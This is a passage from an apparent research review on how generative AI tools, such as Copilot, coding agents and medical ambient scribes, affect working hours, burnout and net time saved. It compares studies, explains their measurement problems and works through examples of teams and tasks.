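Exposure is also a poor measure of use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in who adopts generative AI, but far from all of it. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted it. The diary study therefore counts many people as exposed who never used a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues tried to approximate actual use by looking separately at the states where people searched most for ChatGPT. The effect was larger there, as one would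 expect, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

Exposed jobs also tend to be ones people can do from home, especially towards the top of the scale, and home-working habits were still changing in 2023. In the long-run analysis, "AI" covers much ordinary digital technology. The paper's examples of high-impact AI patents include Apple's multi-touch gestures and a doorbell communication system. A link between such patents and long hours may reflect office work in the smartphone era rather than AI assistants in particular.

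The study by Jiang and colleagues should not reassure managers whose teams are already overworked. Hours rose only in occupations where people did not already work long weeks, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI mainly affects workers with more manageable schedules. But the group with long weeks, defined as 45 hours or more, had just 925 people, and its estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from a fall of 18 hours a week to a rise of 15.

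### Tests of monitoring and bargaining power

The diary data also allow tests of the two mechanisms in the model that don't involve speed. To test monitoring, Jiang and colleagues used the sudden move to remote work in 2020, when many employers began supervising staff through software. They scored 65 occupations that people could do from home by how much AI surveillance technology could increase monitoring. After 2020, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this score was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week among employees. They found no significant effect among the self-employed, who have no employer monitoring them.

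The comparison with the self-employed is useful because general disruption during the pandemic should have affected both groups. It is not conclusive, because only about a tenth of respondents are self-employed and a small sample can easily miss an effect. The score also measures where monitoring software could be useful, not where employers installed it. Still, the result matches the model's prediction. Reviews on the job site Glassdoor also match it, as they contain more complaints about surveillance in occupations more exposed to AI.

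To examine the role of bargaining power, the study compared labour markets where employers compete hard for staff with those where they don't. One measure of competition was the number of vacancies relative to employment in a worker's state and occupation. In the bottom three quarters of this measure, a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile in how strongly AI complements a job went with about 2 more hours of work. In the top quarter, where workers have the most alternatives, the effect was 2.9 hours smaller, so hours did not rise and may have fallen slightly. The effect was also smaller where hiring was less dominated by a few large employers, but the difference was only 0.75 hours and of borderline statistical significance.

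The evidence on whether competition for customers affects the increase in hours is mixed. The increase almost disappeared in industries where a few companies hold most of the market and can keep more of the gain. But when market power was measured by how similar rival firms' products are, the difference between firms with more and less market power was not significant.

Workers did receive some of the gains. Hourly wages rose where AI complemented the job, by about 2.3% for an interquartile rise when comparing within occupations. But Glassdoor ratings of overall satisfaction and work-life balance fell with exposure, by less than 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Even a drop this small is not what one would expect if workers had received a large share of the gains.

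The longer days do not seem to result from staff cuts that left the remaining employees with more work. Jiang and colleagues found no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment level. But their data end in 2023 and exclude technology companies, so they do not cover later redundancies at those companies.

### What Danish employment records show

Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used chatbots, so the study did not have to rely on exposure. They invited 115,000 workers, and 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces responded. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of each person's hours, earnings and job. The researchers could then compare how the hours of users and non-users had changed since before ChatGPT appeared.

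Looking at changes in hours is important because people who use AI already tend to work long hours. In a survey for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), each additional ten hours in a person's working week was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of using generative AI.

The study found no average change in hours or earnings. The data rule out average effects larger than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week, the usual full-time week in Denmark. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, those who reported large productivity gains and those whose employers encouraged and invested in the tools. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Changes in total employment and the wage bill were also no different at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

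Some users moved to a different occupation and then saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to affect the average. They may also have been about to move into better-paid work anyway.

Recorded hours may not include all the hours a person works. The register relies on employers' reports to the Danish authorities, and a salaried employee who finishes a document at home in the evening will usually not report that time to anyone. She isn't paid for it either, so it would not show up in her earnings. The Danish study is therefore strong evidence about paid hours but weak evidence about unpaid ones. The 11 occupations include software developers, lawyers, teachers and journalists, and unpaid evening work is not rare in any of these four.

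The comparison could also miss a change that affects everybody. If clients start to expect same-day replies because AI makes them possible, people who have never used a chatbot may also have to stay late. Users and non-users would then both work more, and the difference between them would stay at zero. Comparing whole workplaces, as Humlum and Vestergaard also did, would detect such pressure within one firm but not across an industry.

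Finally, the Danish data end in December 2024, when most people were still using AI for a small part of their week. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* points out that in studies of employment, if AI accounts for about 5% of working time, even a strong effect within that 5% makes little difference to the total. The same is true of hours. If someone uses a chatbot for two hours a week, saves one hour and takes it as time off, her week is less than 3% shorter.

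### What the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial shows

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs for email, documents and video meetings. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees, and about half of them, chosen at random, got a licence. For six months, Microsoft's software logged how long the employees spent on email, in meetings and in documents, but not what they wrote.

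In the November 2025 version of their paper, Dillon and colleagues report that 80% of the people with a licence used the tool, and that in the second half of the experiment they spent two fewer hours a week on email. They also worked less outside regular hours. The amount and mix of their tasks did not detectably change.

Other versions of the results, all still easy to find, give different figures for email. The first, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covered about 6,000 of the workers at 56 firms.

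| Version | Whose time | What it counted | Weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Everyone with a licence | Time reading emails | 12 minutes less |
| January 2025 | People who used Copilot | Time reading emails | 31 minutes less |
| May 2025 | Everyone with a licence | Email sessions | 1 hour 17 minutes less |
| May 2025 | People who used it in at least half the weeks | Email sessions | 3 hours 34 minutes less |
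| November 2025 | The 80% who used it, in months four to six | Time on email | 2 hours less |

Two choices account for most of the spread. One is how to define email time. In the May version, a session continues as long as the person opens another email within 15 minutes. Someone who glances at emails at 10:00, 10:12 and 10:24 is therefore recorded as spending at least 24 minutes on email, although she may have read for only three. If a Copilot summary lets her skip the 10:12 email, the gap becomes long enough to end the session, and the software records far less email time although she has saved only a minute of reading. Her working day is not 20 minutes shorter, though she may benefit from being able to concentrate for longer.

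The estimated time saving also depends on which licence holders it covers. The figure of 3 hours 34 minutes comes from attributing the licences' whole effect to people who used Copilot regularly. If occasional users also saved some time, it is too high. For an employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone, the average saving per licence is more useful, since some licences will go unused.

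The figure for work outside regular hours is smaller. In the May version, people spent an average of 2 hours 11 minutes a week on email outside regular hours before the trial, and a licence reduced this by a welcome but modest 18 minutes. This covers only email, so anyone who used the time saved to work on a spreadsheet at home would still appear to have cut back on work outside regular hours.

People with a licence gained 1.4 hours a week of "concentration time", defined as stretches of at least 30 minutes in the working day without email. In the ActivTrak data, by contrast, the average session of focused work became 9% shorter (Fortune, 2026). The trial is better evidence of the tool's effect because it has a comparison group. But half an hour without email can still be full of chat messages, and people may spend it on more work or on less demanding work. The trial did not measure the length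 of the whole working day.

Microsoft sells Copilot, so its role in the study matters. Its marketing team recruited the firms, its products collected the data, and three of the paper's four authors worked at Microsoft Research, with the fourth at Harvard Business School. Random assignment and automatic logging make the result hard to bias, and the paper also reports that meeting time did not fall, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. The selection of participants is a greater problem. The firms were all large and keen to try the tool early, and most did not include their highest-priority workers in the trial because half of the participants would get no licence.

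The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence for the tool. A manager is unlikely to sharply raise a team's quota because two of its members have a new email assistant. The trial therefore shows what people do with saved time when the employer changes nothing else. An employer that gives the tool to a whole department and expects more work from its staff can't assume the same result.

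### Why the results differ

| | American diaries | Danish records | Copilot trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2004 to 2023 | Up to December 2024 | September 2023 to October 2024 |
| What counts as hours | Work that people remember from the day before | Hours in official employment records | Time in Microsoft's programs |
| Comparison | More and less exposed occupations | Chatbot users and non-users in exposed occupations | Staff with and without a licence |
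| Main weakness | No record of who used AI | May miss unpaid work | Few colleagues had the tool |

All three could be right about the same person. Suppose the analyst saves two hours a week on email. She uses them to start another report, as most Danish chatbot users in her position would, but the report takes five hours, so she does the other three at home on Thursday night. Microsoft's software shows two hours less email, her employer records the usual 40 hours, and a time diary for the week shows 43.

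Differences in bargaining power may also play a part. Danish employees are heavily unionised, and most of those in the study negotiate with their employers every year. Under the model, their hours would rise less than those of Americans with few other employers to choose from. Nobody has tested this with the same measure of hours in both countries, so it remains a plausible guess.

These explanations don't remove the disagreement about size. An increase of 3.75 hours is about five times the largest average effect consistent with the Danish data, and unpaid work would have to account for nearly all of the difference. For an AI assistant, it is more reasonable to start by assuming that paid hours will change little in the first two years. The trial gives some reason to hope for slightly less evening email if workloads stay the same. The diary study's findings on monitoring and bargaining, which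 indicate where the risk of longer hours is greatest, are more useful than its headline number.

### Working hours with AI agents

The 2026 evidence on people who supervise AI agents comes mainly from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In that time, the company went from hardly using AI to having it write most of the code, increasingly with agents. After developers adopted AI, their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month. The share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the time between their first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes.

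He and colleagues caution that these traces overstate the increase in hours. A month has about 21 working days, so an additional active day may be one on which the developer was already at work but had previously left no trace. The 40 minutes can also include time away from work, such as dinner, if someone starts an agent at six and checks the result at eight. More working days explained at most a fifth of the rise in output. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the company's target of doubling output could have lengthened their days by itself. Even so, the shift towards evenings is a warning sign, because an agent that runs for an hour gives people a reason to check on it after they have gone home.

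The running time of agents is a poor guide to how long people work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent time per day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. A dashboard of agent hours can therefore make a team look exhausted or extremely productive when its members worked an ordinary day.

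Agents may also add work that nobody would otherwise have done. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents, 44 people described something they had done in the past month only because the agent existed. Only one said that the work would have happened anyway, more slowly. The question asked for this kind of work, so the answers do not show how common it is. But respondents also described much of their general use of agents as exploring, working with unfamiliar code or taking on tasks they would otherwise have put off. When people have such a backlog, they can spend the time they save on it, and the model's assumption that more output is always useful becomes realistic.

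### When to expect longer hours

A manager can make a reasonable forecast by looking at the team and its terms of employment before looking at the tool. Hours are more likely to rise under the following conditions:

- More work is waiting. The team has a backlog, clients who would buy more, or projects that were too expensive before AI. This follows from the model, and the accounts of coding agents support it.
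- Results have a greater influence on pay, promotion or job security than before. This also follows from the model, although none of the studies of hours tested it directly.
- The tool shows managers more of what each person does. The American diaries support this for employees who can work from home.
- Staff would find it hard to get a similar job elsewhere, or customers receive most of the savings. The evidence for the first is reasonably good by one measure and weak by the other, and the evidence on customers is mixed.
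- Staff are on fixed salaries and nobody records their extra hours. The employer then pays nothing for a longer evening and may not notice it.
- Agents keep running after people go home. So far, the evidence for this comes from one company and cannot separate the agents from the target that came with them.

The same AI assistant could affect working hours differently in a payroll office and a consultancy. The payroll office has to issue 3,000 payslips a month and has no need to issue more. Its staff are paid by the hour and finish at five, so the tool should reduce their work or leave some slack. The main uncertainty is whether the employer will cut posts. The consultancy has more potential clients than it can serve, promotes people by the revenue they bring in and doesn't record overtime. Its manager should expect longer weeks even if the tool works perfectly, and will have to check diaries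 for the extra hours because timesheets will probably still show 40.

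## Choosing tasks whose automation relieves staff

The task an employer hands to AI first can affect how exhausted staff are, even if their hours barely change. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have measured exhaustion in randomised trials and hospitals have given similar staff very different kinds of AI.

### How an ambient scribe changes the writing of a note

Doctors have to record what each patient reported, what the examination showed and what should happen next. Many type while the patient is talking and finish their notes in the evening. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) measured this work at five American academic health systems. Before they had a scribe, clinicians spent about 2.7 hours on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. They also spent about 3.5 hours in the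 electronic record outside their schedule, partly on the same notes.

The following steps in working with an ambient scribe come from two sources. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) observed consultations in England for *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, and Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) studied six American health systems for *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*.

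1. The doctor asks for the patient's consent and starts recording on a computer or phone.
2. They talk, and the doctor mostly stops typing. She may have to voice reasoning that she used to write down silently, because the software can only use what it hears.
3. She stops the recording, and the software turns the conversation into a draft note in the usual format.
4. She reads the draft and corrects it. In the American system, she can highlight a passage to see the transcript or hear the recording behind it.
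5. The note goes into the patient's record automatically, or she copies and pastes it.

A clinician who uses an AI scribe checks a note about a conversation she has just had instead of writing one. She usually has little to correct. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), by Harvey, Morita and colleagues, reports clinicians' ratings of 494 drafts in Hawaii. About 84% of the drafts needed changes to less than a quarter of the text, including 21% that needed none, but 8% needed changes to more than half.

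Checking still takes up some of the time saved. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that, in simulated appointments, an AI scribe cut documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% of the encounter but did not significantly shorten the encounter itself. Some of the English notes were also generic and less useful for helping clinicians remember the patient.

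### Two trials against usual care

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) report a trial of 238 physicians from 14 specialties. For two months, one group used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another used a rival product, Nabla, and the third worked as usual.

AI scribes saved physicians little time in one trial. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also sped up, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so the tool itself saved 23 seconds per note. The reduction reported in the trial was 9.5% for Nabla and 1.7% for DAX, another scribe, which was well within the margin of error.

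Physicians nevertheless reported less strain with both products. On a task load scale from 0 to 400, scores fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, compared with the control group. Work exhaustion fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla on a scale from 0 to 4. DAX saved less time but had, if anything, the clearer effect on strain, because both of Nabla's results were just short of statistical significance. The physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, which probably weakened all these effects. They also said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns.

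Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report on the staggered trial, which tested another scribe, Abridge, with 66 practitioners over 24 weeks. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Afshar and Baumann report that the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

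Professional fulfilment did not clearly rise. The estimated gain was 0.14 points, with a 95% range of 0.004 to 0.28. That range just excludes zero, but the trial had two main outcomes, so each had to meet a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The result would make sense if a scribe removes a tiring chore but leaves the rest of the job unchanged.

Practitioners in this trial spent about 22 minutes less per day on notes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day in the full data, but when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations, the drop shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant. The participants had all said they were willing to use the tool, and the median participant used it for 71% of notes. Staff who are reluctant to use it may get less relief.

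In a third trial, *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with each. One product saved about three minutes more per day and users liked it better, but it did not reduce burnout meaningfully more than the other. Since every participant had a scribe, the trial can't show how much of the fall in burnout would have happened without one.

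### Larger drops in burnout from weaker studies

The most impressive figures come from studies without a control group. Olson and colleagues surveyed clinicians before they started using Abridge and again after 30 days, and burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. This is weaker evidence than the trials. Apart from the missing control group and the short follow-up, it has three other problems:

- The participants were volunteers. Of 451 people, 272 completed both surveys, and the burnout analysis covered only 186.
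- The surveys were not anonymous, and Abridge itself distributed them at five of the six health systems.
- The questions in the second survey began with the words "With Abridge", which may have prompted people to rate the product.

The researchers who analysed the data received no money from Abridge and had registered their plan in advance, but that does not make up for the missing control group. Harvey and colleagues got a less striking result with a similar design over three months in Hawaii. Clinicians' ratings of mental demand fell from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20. Burnout fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, which could be due to chance in a group of 79.

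Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals. They combined three before-and-after studies of burnout, including the one by Olson and colleagues, and found a pooled odds ratio of 0.47. Odds are the number of people with burnout divided by the number without it. If 50 of a hospital's 100 clinicians are burnt out, the odds are 1, and an odds ratio of 0.47 would reduce the number of burnt-out clinicians to about 32.

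The review gives two ranges around that figure. The confidence interval, from 0.25 to 0.86, describes the uncertainty about the average effect, and would leave between 20 and 46 clinicians burnt out. The prediction interval, from 0.06 to 3.82, describes what might happen at the next hospital, which may differ from the average. If that hospital started with 50 burnt-out clinicians, it could end up with anywhere from 6 to 79.

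Burnout fell by 13 to 22 percentage points in all three studies, and no hospital saw anything close to a rise to 79. The interval is so wide because three studies show very little about how much the effect varies between hospitals. The standard formula therefore multiplies the standard error by about 12.7 instead of the usual 2 or so. Given this uncertainty, a hospital board should not treat the average as a forecast, and should run its own pilot with a comparison group.

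The odds ratio is also less reliable because none of the studies behind it was a randomised trial. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the burnout evidence as low and suspect that disappointing results went unpublished. Their separate estimate for work exhaustion, a fall of 0.35 points, includes both trials against usual care, but it also includes a before-and-after study of a different tool, which drafts replies to patients' messages.

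### AI that reads images or raises alarms

Other kinds of medical AI have had mixed effects on workload. Gong and colleagues describe a German hospital that introduced software to mark suspicious areas on prostate scans. Radiologists' reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes per case, but their perceived workload did not change significantly. After an American children's emergency department introduced AI alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, staff ratings of their workload rose from 43 to 57 out of 100.

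A likely explanation, as with the Chinese radiologists, is that these tools add a task without removing one. A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse, who can't dismiss it without looking at the patient. A scribe's draft, by contrast, replaces text the doctor would otherwise have to write.

However, decision support can also reduce workload. In a simulation with 44 Australian doctors and nurses, workload scored 57.1 with a digital guide to massive blood transfusions and 64.5 with the paper version. The digital guide replaced something staff already had to consult. The review rates the evidence on both imaging AI and decision support as very low-certainty because the studies are few, small and contradictory. This evidence is enough to justify a trial period before a hospital switches on alerts everywhere, but not enough to rule alerts out.

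### What happens to the minutes saved

Rotenstein and colleagues compared how work changed for 1,809 clinicians who got a scribe and 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, documentation time fell by 16 minutes, or about 10%, and total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, or 3%. The average number of visits fell in both groups, but by less among users, who saw 0.49 more patients a week than they otherwise would have.

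Many of these clinicians also teach or do research, and their scheduled patient hours may fill only two days a week, so they may not save the 16 minutes a day that news reports often describe. We can estimate how much of the saved time goes to extra patients by assuming that a user has 28.2 visits a week (the average before clinicians started using the scribe), that each visit takes half an hour of the schedule, and that extra visits are as long as the others.

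| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in eight scheduled hours | 8 ÷ 0.5 | 16 |
| Documentation time saved per visit | 16 minutes ÷ 16 | 1 minute |
| Saved per week | 28.2 × 1 minute | 28 minutes |
| Time taken by extra visits | 0.49 × 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Left over | 28 − 15 | 13 minutes a week |

The extra visits absorb about 52% of the saving. The assumed length of a visit does not affect this percentage, because shorter visits reduce the saving and the time spent on extra visits by the same proportion. The percentage depends heavily on the number of extra visits, which has a 95% range of 0.17 to 0.81 a week. Across that range, the extra visits absorb between 18% and 86% of the saving.

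The calculation also leaves out work that a visit creates later, such as test results and messages. Before the scribe, clinicians spent about 26 minutes in the record outside the schedule for every scheduled hour. If an extra visit adds a proportional share of that work, it uses up about 75% of the time saved. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more, 27 minutes per eight hours, but they also took on a full extra visit a week. Even without counting the later work, that visit used up 59% of their saving.

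With so little time left over, evening work was unlikely to shrink much. Record use outside scheduled hours fell by 3 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which was not statistically significant. After-hours work fell more in some groups, notably by about 20 minutes among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Some of the study's alternative analyses also found an overall decrease. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours charting fell by "up to 16.6%" at one American health system, which is more useful as an upper limit than as an expected result.

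Most users in the study by Rotenstein and colleagues had chosen to adopt a scribe. The researchers compared each clinician with their own past, which controls for stable differences between people but not for the possibility that some clinicians signed up just as they were planning to reorganise their work.

### Why burnout might fall more than time does

A minute saved per visit seems too little to explain a large drop in burnout. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of that study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings are "unlikely to fully account for" the change. Some of the relief may come from what the doctor no longer has to do during the consultation. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* notes that documentation contributes to burnout through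 effort, awkward software and interference with patient contact, as well as time.

A small Singapore study by Tan and other researchers, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (2026), supports this. Trained observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations. With the scribe, documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3, and the total time per patient did not change significantly. But the clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation instead of 70%. Listening while typing and remembering is demanding, so a doctor who can just listen may be less tired after a consultation of the same length.

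How staff use the saved time may matter too. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spend some of it on messages, test results and checking records, and may find that more worthwhile than writing notes. In interviews after Afshar and Baumann's trial, participants described less stress and more attention to the patient. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital took the AI scribe away. Only ten people gave interviews, and they used the scribe for most or nearly all of their visits.

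People may also report feeling better just because they know they have a promising new tool, and they may overestimate how much it helps. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians who said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside the clinic fell from 25 to 6. But the software's logs for heavy users showed a saving of less than four minutes a day, which could have been due to chance.

The largest drops in burnout were among volunteers, with no control group. The study of documentation time compared users with non-users and included many people who rarely used the tool. These differences in study design may explain part of the gap between the drop in burnout and the time saved. Both trials that used usual care as the comparison still found less exhaustion, so some relief is probably real, but its size over a year or more is unknown.

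### Five criteria for choosing a task

Comparing scribes with the tools that did less well suggests criteria for choosing which tasks to automate. Nobody has tested these criteria as a set.

- **Staff dislike it.** Removing a chore is more likely to bring relief than removing the part of the job that people are proud of. The employer should ask the staff, since a manager may take a task for drudgery that they find restful or use to think.
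- **It comes up often.** A small saving adds up only over many repetitions, and people get used to a tool that they open several times a day.
- **It is quick to check.** A doctor can compare a draft with a conversation she remembers. A radiologist has to read the scan again to know whether the software is right.
- **Mistakes are cheap and easy to correct.** Medical notes meet this only in part, because a missing allergy can harm a patient. This is why the doctor has to read every draft, and why there is a limit to the time a scribe can save.
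- **The quota does not rise with the speed.** Even half an extra visit a week absorbed about half of the time saved.

The evidence for the criteria is medical, so the following example of applying them to an office job is inference. A claims handler at an insurance company takes 12 customer calls a day, and her employer is considering using AI for four tasks.

| Task | Disliked and frequent? | Quick to check? | Cost of a mistake |
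|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up calls | Yes, 12 times a day | Yes, she was on the call | Usually low, but higher for amounts and promises |
| Asking customers for missing documents | Yes, several times a day | Yes, against a short list | Low, the customer asks again |
| Deciding whether a policy covers a loss | Frequent, but the part she enjoys | No, she has to reread the policy and the file | High, a customer may wrongly get nothing |
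| Flagging possible fraud | A new task, several alerts a day | No, each alert needs an investigation | High, she may accuse an honest customer |

Writing up calls is the best place to start, because it is the task most like writing a medical note. Requesting missing documents is more like drafting replies to patients. In the before-and-after study reviewed by Gong and colleagues, 162 physicians reported that their task load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100 with a tool that drafts those replies, but the study had no control group. Coverage decisions and fraud alerts are more like the scans and the sepsis warnings. The insurer may have good reasons to automate them, such as catching more fraud, but it should plan for more work and not promise relief.

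Raising the quota could undo the benefit of even the best choice of task. Suppose the claims handler takes 12 calls a day, and each write-up now takes two minutes, including the check, instead of six. She saves 48 minutes a day. If an average call lasts 20 minutes, or 22 with the write-up, raising her target to 14 calls would use up 44 of those minutes. She would also have two more upset customers to deal with and fewer pauses between calls. This risk is probably greater for her than for a doctor, because call centres often set daily targets and the recordings make her easier to monitor.

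A pilot of four to six weeks should show whether the task was a poor choice. One warning sign is that people who were keen at first stop using the tool, or use it only when a manager is watching. Another is that they rewrite most drafts or keep their own notes, because they then have the tool's drafts to read and are still doing the writing themselves. Longer records are a less obvious sign, because somebody has to read the extra text later. Notes in the Hawaiian study grew by 7%. If staff stop correcting drafts, the drafts may have become very good, or people may have stopped reading them. The employer can find out by comparing a few finished records with the original conversations.

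## Counting the time spent prompting, checking and correcting

When an AI assistant writes up the claims handler's calls, she still has to check each text. If she overlooks a wrong amount, a colleague in the payments department may need an hour to put it right. Her employer will overestimate the benefit if it counts only the typing she no longer does. Net time saved takes everybody's time into account:

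net time saved = gross saving − prompting − checking − correcting − moving data between tools − colleagues' repairs

The gross saving is the time a person would have needed to do the tool's work by hand. Prompting includes giving the tool background information as well as instructions. Checking, or verification work, means making sure the output is right before relying on it, and correcting means fixing any errors. Moving data means copying text or figures from one program to another. The last item covers only the time colleagues spend beyond what they would have spent reading a version made by hand.

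*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* analysed 67 answers from technical staff at the software company JetBrains about what had taken up their time when using coding agents. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of the answers, technical trouble such as logins and outages in 24%, prompting and steering in 21%, and checking in 18%.

Someone who times a task from start to finish has already included her own prompting, checking and correcting. She should then subtract only her colleagues' time, or she will count her own minutes twice.

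### A week in a team of five

Suppose the analyst also writes a weekly market review for the four other people on her team. It used to take her six hours, and an AI assistant now does five hours' worth of that work.

| Who spends or saves the time | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Analyst: writing that the tool takes over | +5.00 |
| Analyst: prompting | −0.50 |
| Analyst: checking | −0.50 |
| Analyst: correcting | −0.75 |
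| Analyst: moving data between tools | −0.25 |
| Analyst's own balance | +3.00 |
| Accountant: recalculates a table that doesn't add up | −1.25 |
| Product manager: rewrites a vague section for a client | −1.00 |
| Sales manager: tracks down the source of two figures | −0.75 |
| Team leader: reads twelve pages instead of five | −0.50 |
| The team's balance | −0.50 |

The analyst gains three hours and would truthfully say so in a survey. Her colleagues lose three and a half, so the team is half an hour worse off. No colleague loses more than 75 minutes, and each may attribute the lost time to a busy week.

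### How much time workers say they save

The broadest figures on time saved come from the U.S. Census Bureau's March 2026 survey. The Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. The results came in ranges, so calculating an average requires assuming a value for each range.

| Answer | Share of users | Assumed hours | Share × hours |
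|---|---|---|---|
| Needed extra time | 3% | −1 | −0.03 |
| Saved nothing | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Saved less than one hour | 25% | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Saved one to two hours | 31% | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Saved three to four hours | 15% | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Saved more than four hours | 15% | 6 | 0.90 |

The last column adds up to about 2, so the average saving is about two hours a week, even after correcting for the shares adding up to 99%. The values for the first and last rows are guesses, because those ranges have no outer limit. The overall average would be 1.9 hours if people in the last row saved 5 hours on average, and 2.6 if they saved 10.

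Most users save less than the average. By this estimate, the 15% in the last row account for nearly half of all the time saved, while 38% of users saved less than an hour, saved nothing or lost time. If an employer buys a licence for everyone, some people will probably not use it. Of the 55% of workers who had ever used AI on the job, 30% had not done so in the previous week. Two hours saved per active user therefore comes to about 45 minutes per worker.

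A careful answer to the question already includes the respondent's own prompting and checking time, because that is part of how long the work took with AI. But the answers are estimates, and METR's experiment with software developers showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed. The answers also leave out time that colleagues lose. In the example, the analyst would be in the group that saved three to four hours, and her answer would not include the 75 minutes the accountant lost.

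Reported time savings are much higher in surveys of keener users. Many of the regular users BCG surveyed said they saved a full workday a week. Only about a third of the active users in the Census Bureau's survey had used AI every day of the week they were asked about.

### Glean's 6.4 hours of "botsitting"

Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) report in *The Work AI Index 2026* that workers spend 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", their word for making AI usable. Workers spend 2.3 of those hours giving the tools background information, 2.2 supervising their output and 1.7 finding and fixing mistakes. The remaining 0.2 hours go to other tasks, such as switching between tools and cleaning up after a handoff.

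The survey covered 6,000 full-time employees who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. It ran in December 2025 and January 2026. The hours are the employees' own estimates of how they divide their time with AI. Hinds and colleagues warn that people may misremember or give answers that make them look good. They also note that the sample leans towards technology companies, senior staff and heavy users of AI.

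The research institute behind the survey belongs to Glean, which sells AI software for workplaces. According to Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the software connects AI to a company's own information. Supplying such information by hand is the largest item in the 6.4 hours, so the survey result gives employers a reason to buy Glean's software. The figure may still be about right for heavy users, but an employer should compare it with the time its own staff spend before buying software to reduce that time.

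Glean's 6.4 hours are the time AI takes up before any benefit is counted, whereas the Census Bureau's average saving of two hours is what remains after people have allowed for the time they themselves spend on it. Subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that a typical user loses more than four hours a week to AI. Only 3% of the Census Bureau's respondents said they had lost any time by using it.

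Both figures could be true of the same person. Glean puts botsitting at 37% of the time people spend with AI, which implies a total of about 17.3 hours a week. Producing work with AI takes another 6.2 hours, and learning and building agents takes the rest. Suppose an employee spends 12.6 hours a week producing work with AI and botsitting, and would have needed 14.6 hours to do the same work by hand. She saves two hours, the Census Bureau's average, even though she spends 6.4 hours botsitting. But the two surveys mostly describe different people, since few of the Census Bureau's respondents are likely to spend 17 hours a week with AI.

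Glean also reports that AI automation saves workers about 11 hours a week, but that botsitting takes back more than half of it. That would leave 4.6 hours, but only if respondents had not already subtracted the time they spend checking. The 11 hours may not measure time saved, however. The same respondents said that AI automates 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. If Glean calculated the 11 hours from that percentage, they measure how much AI produces and are weak evidence of how much time workers save.

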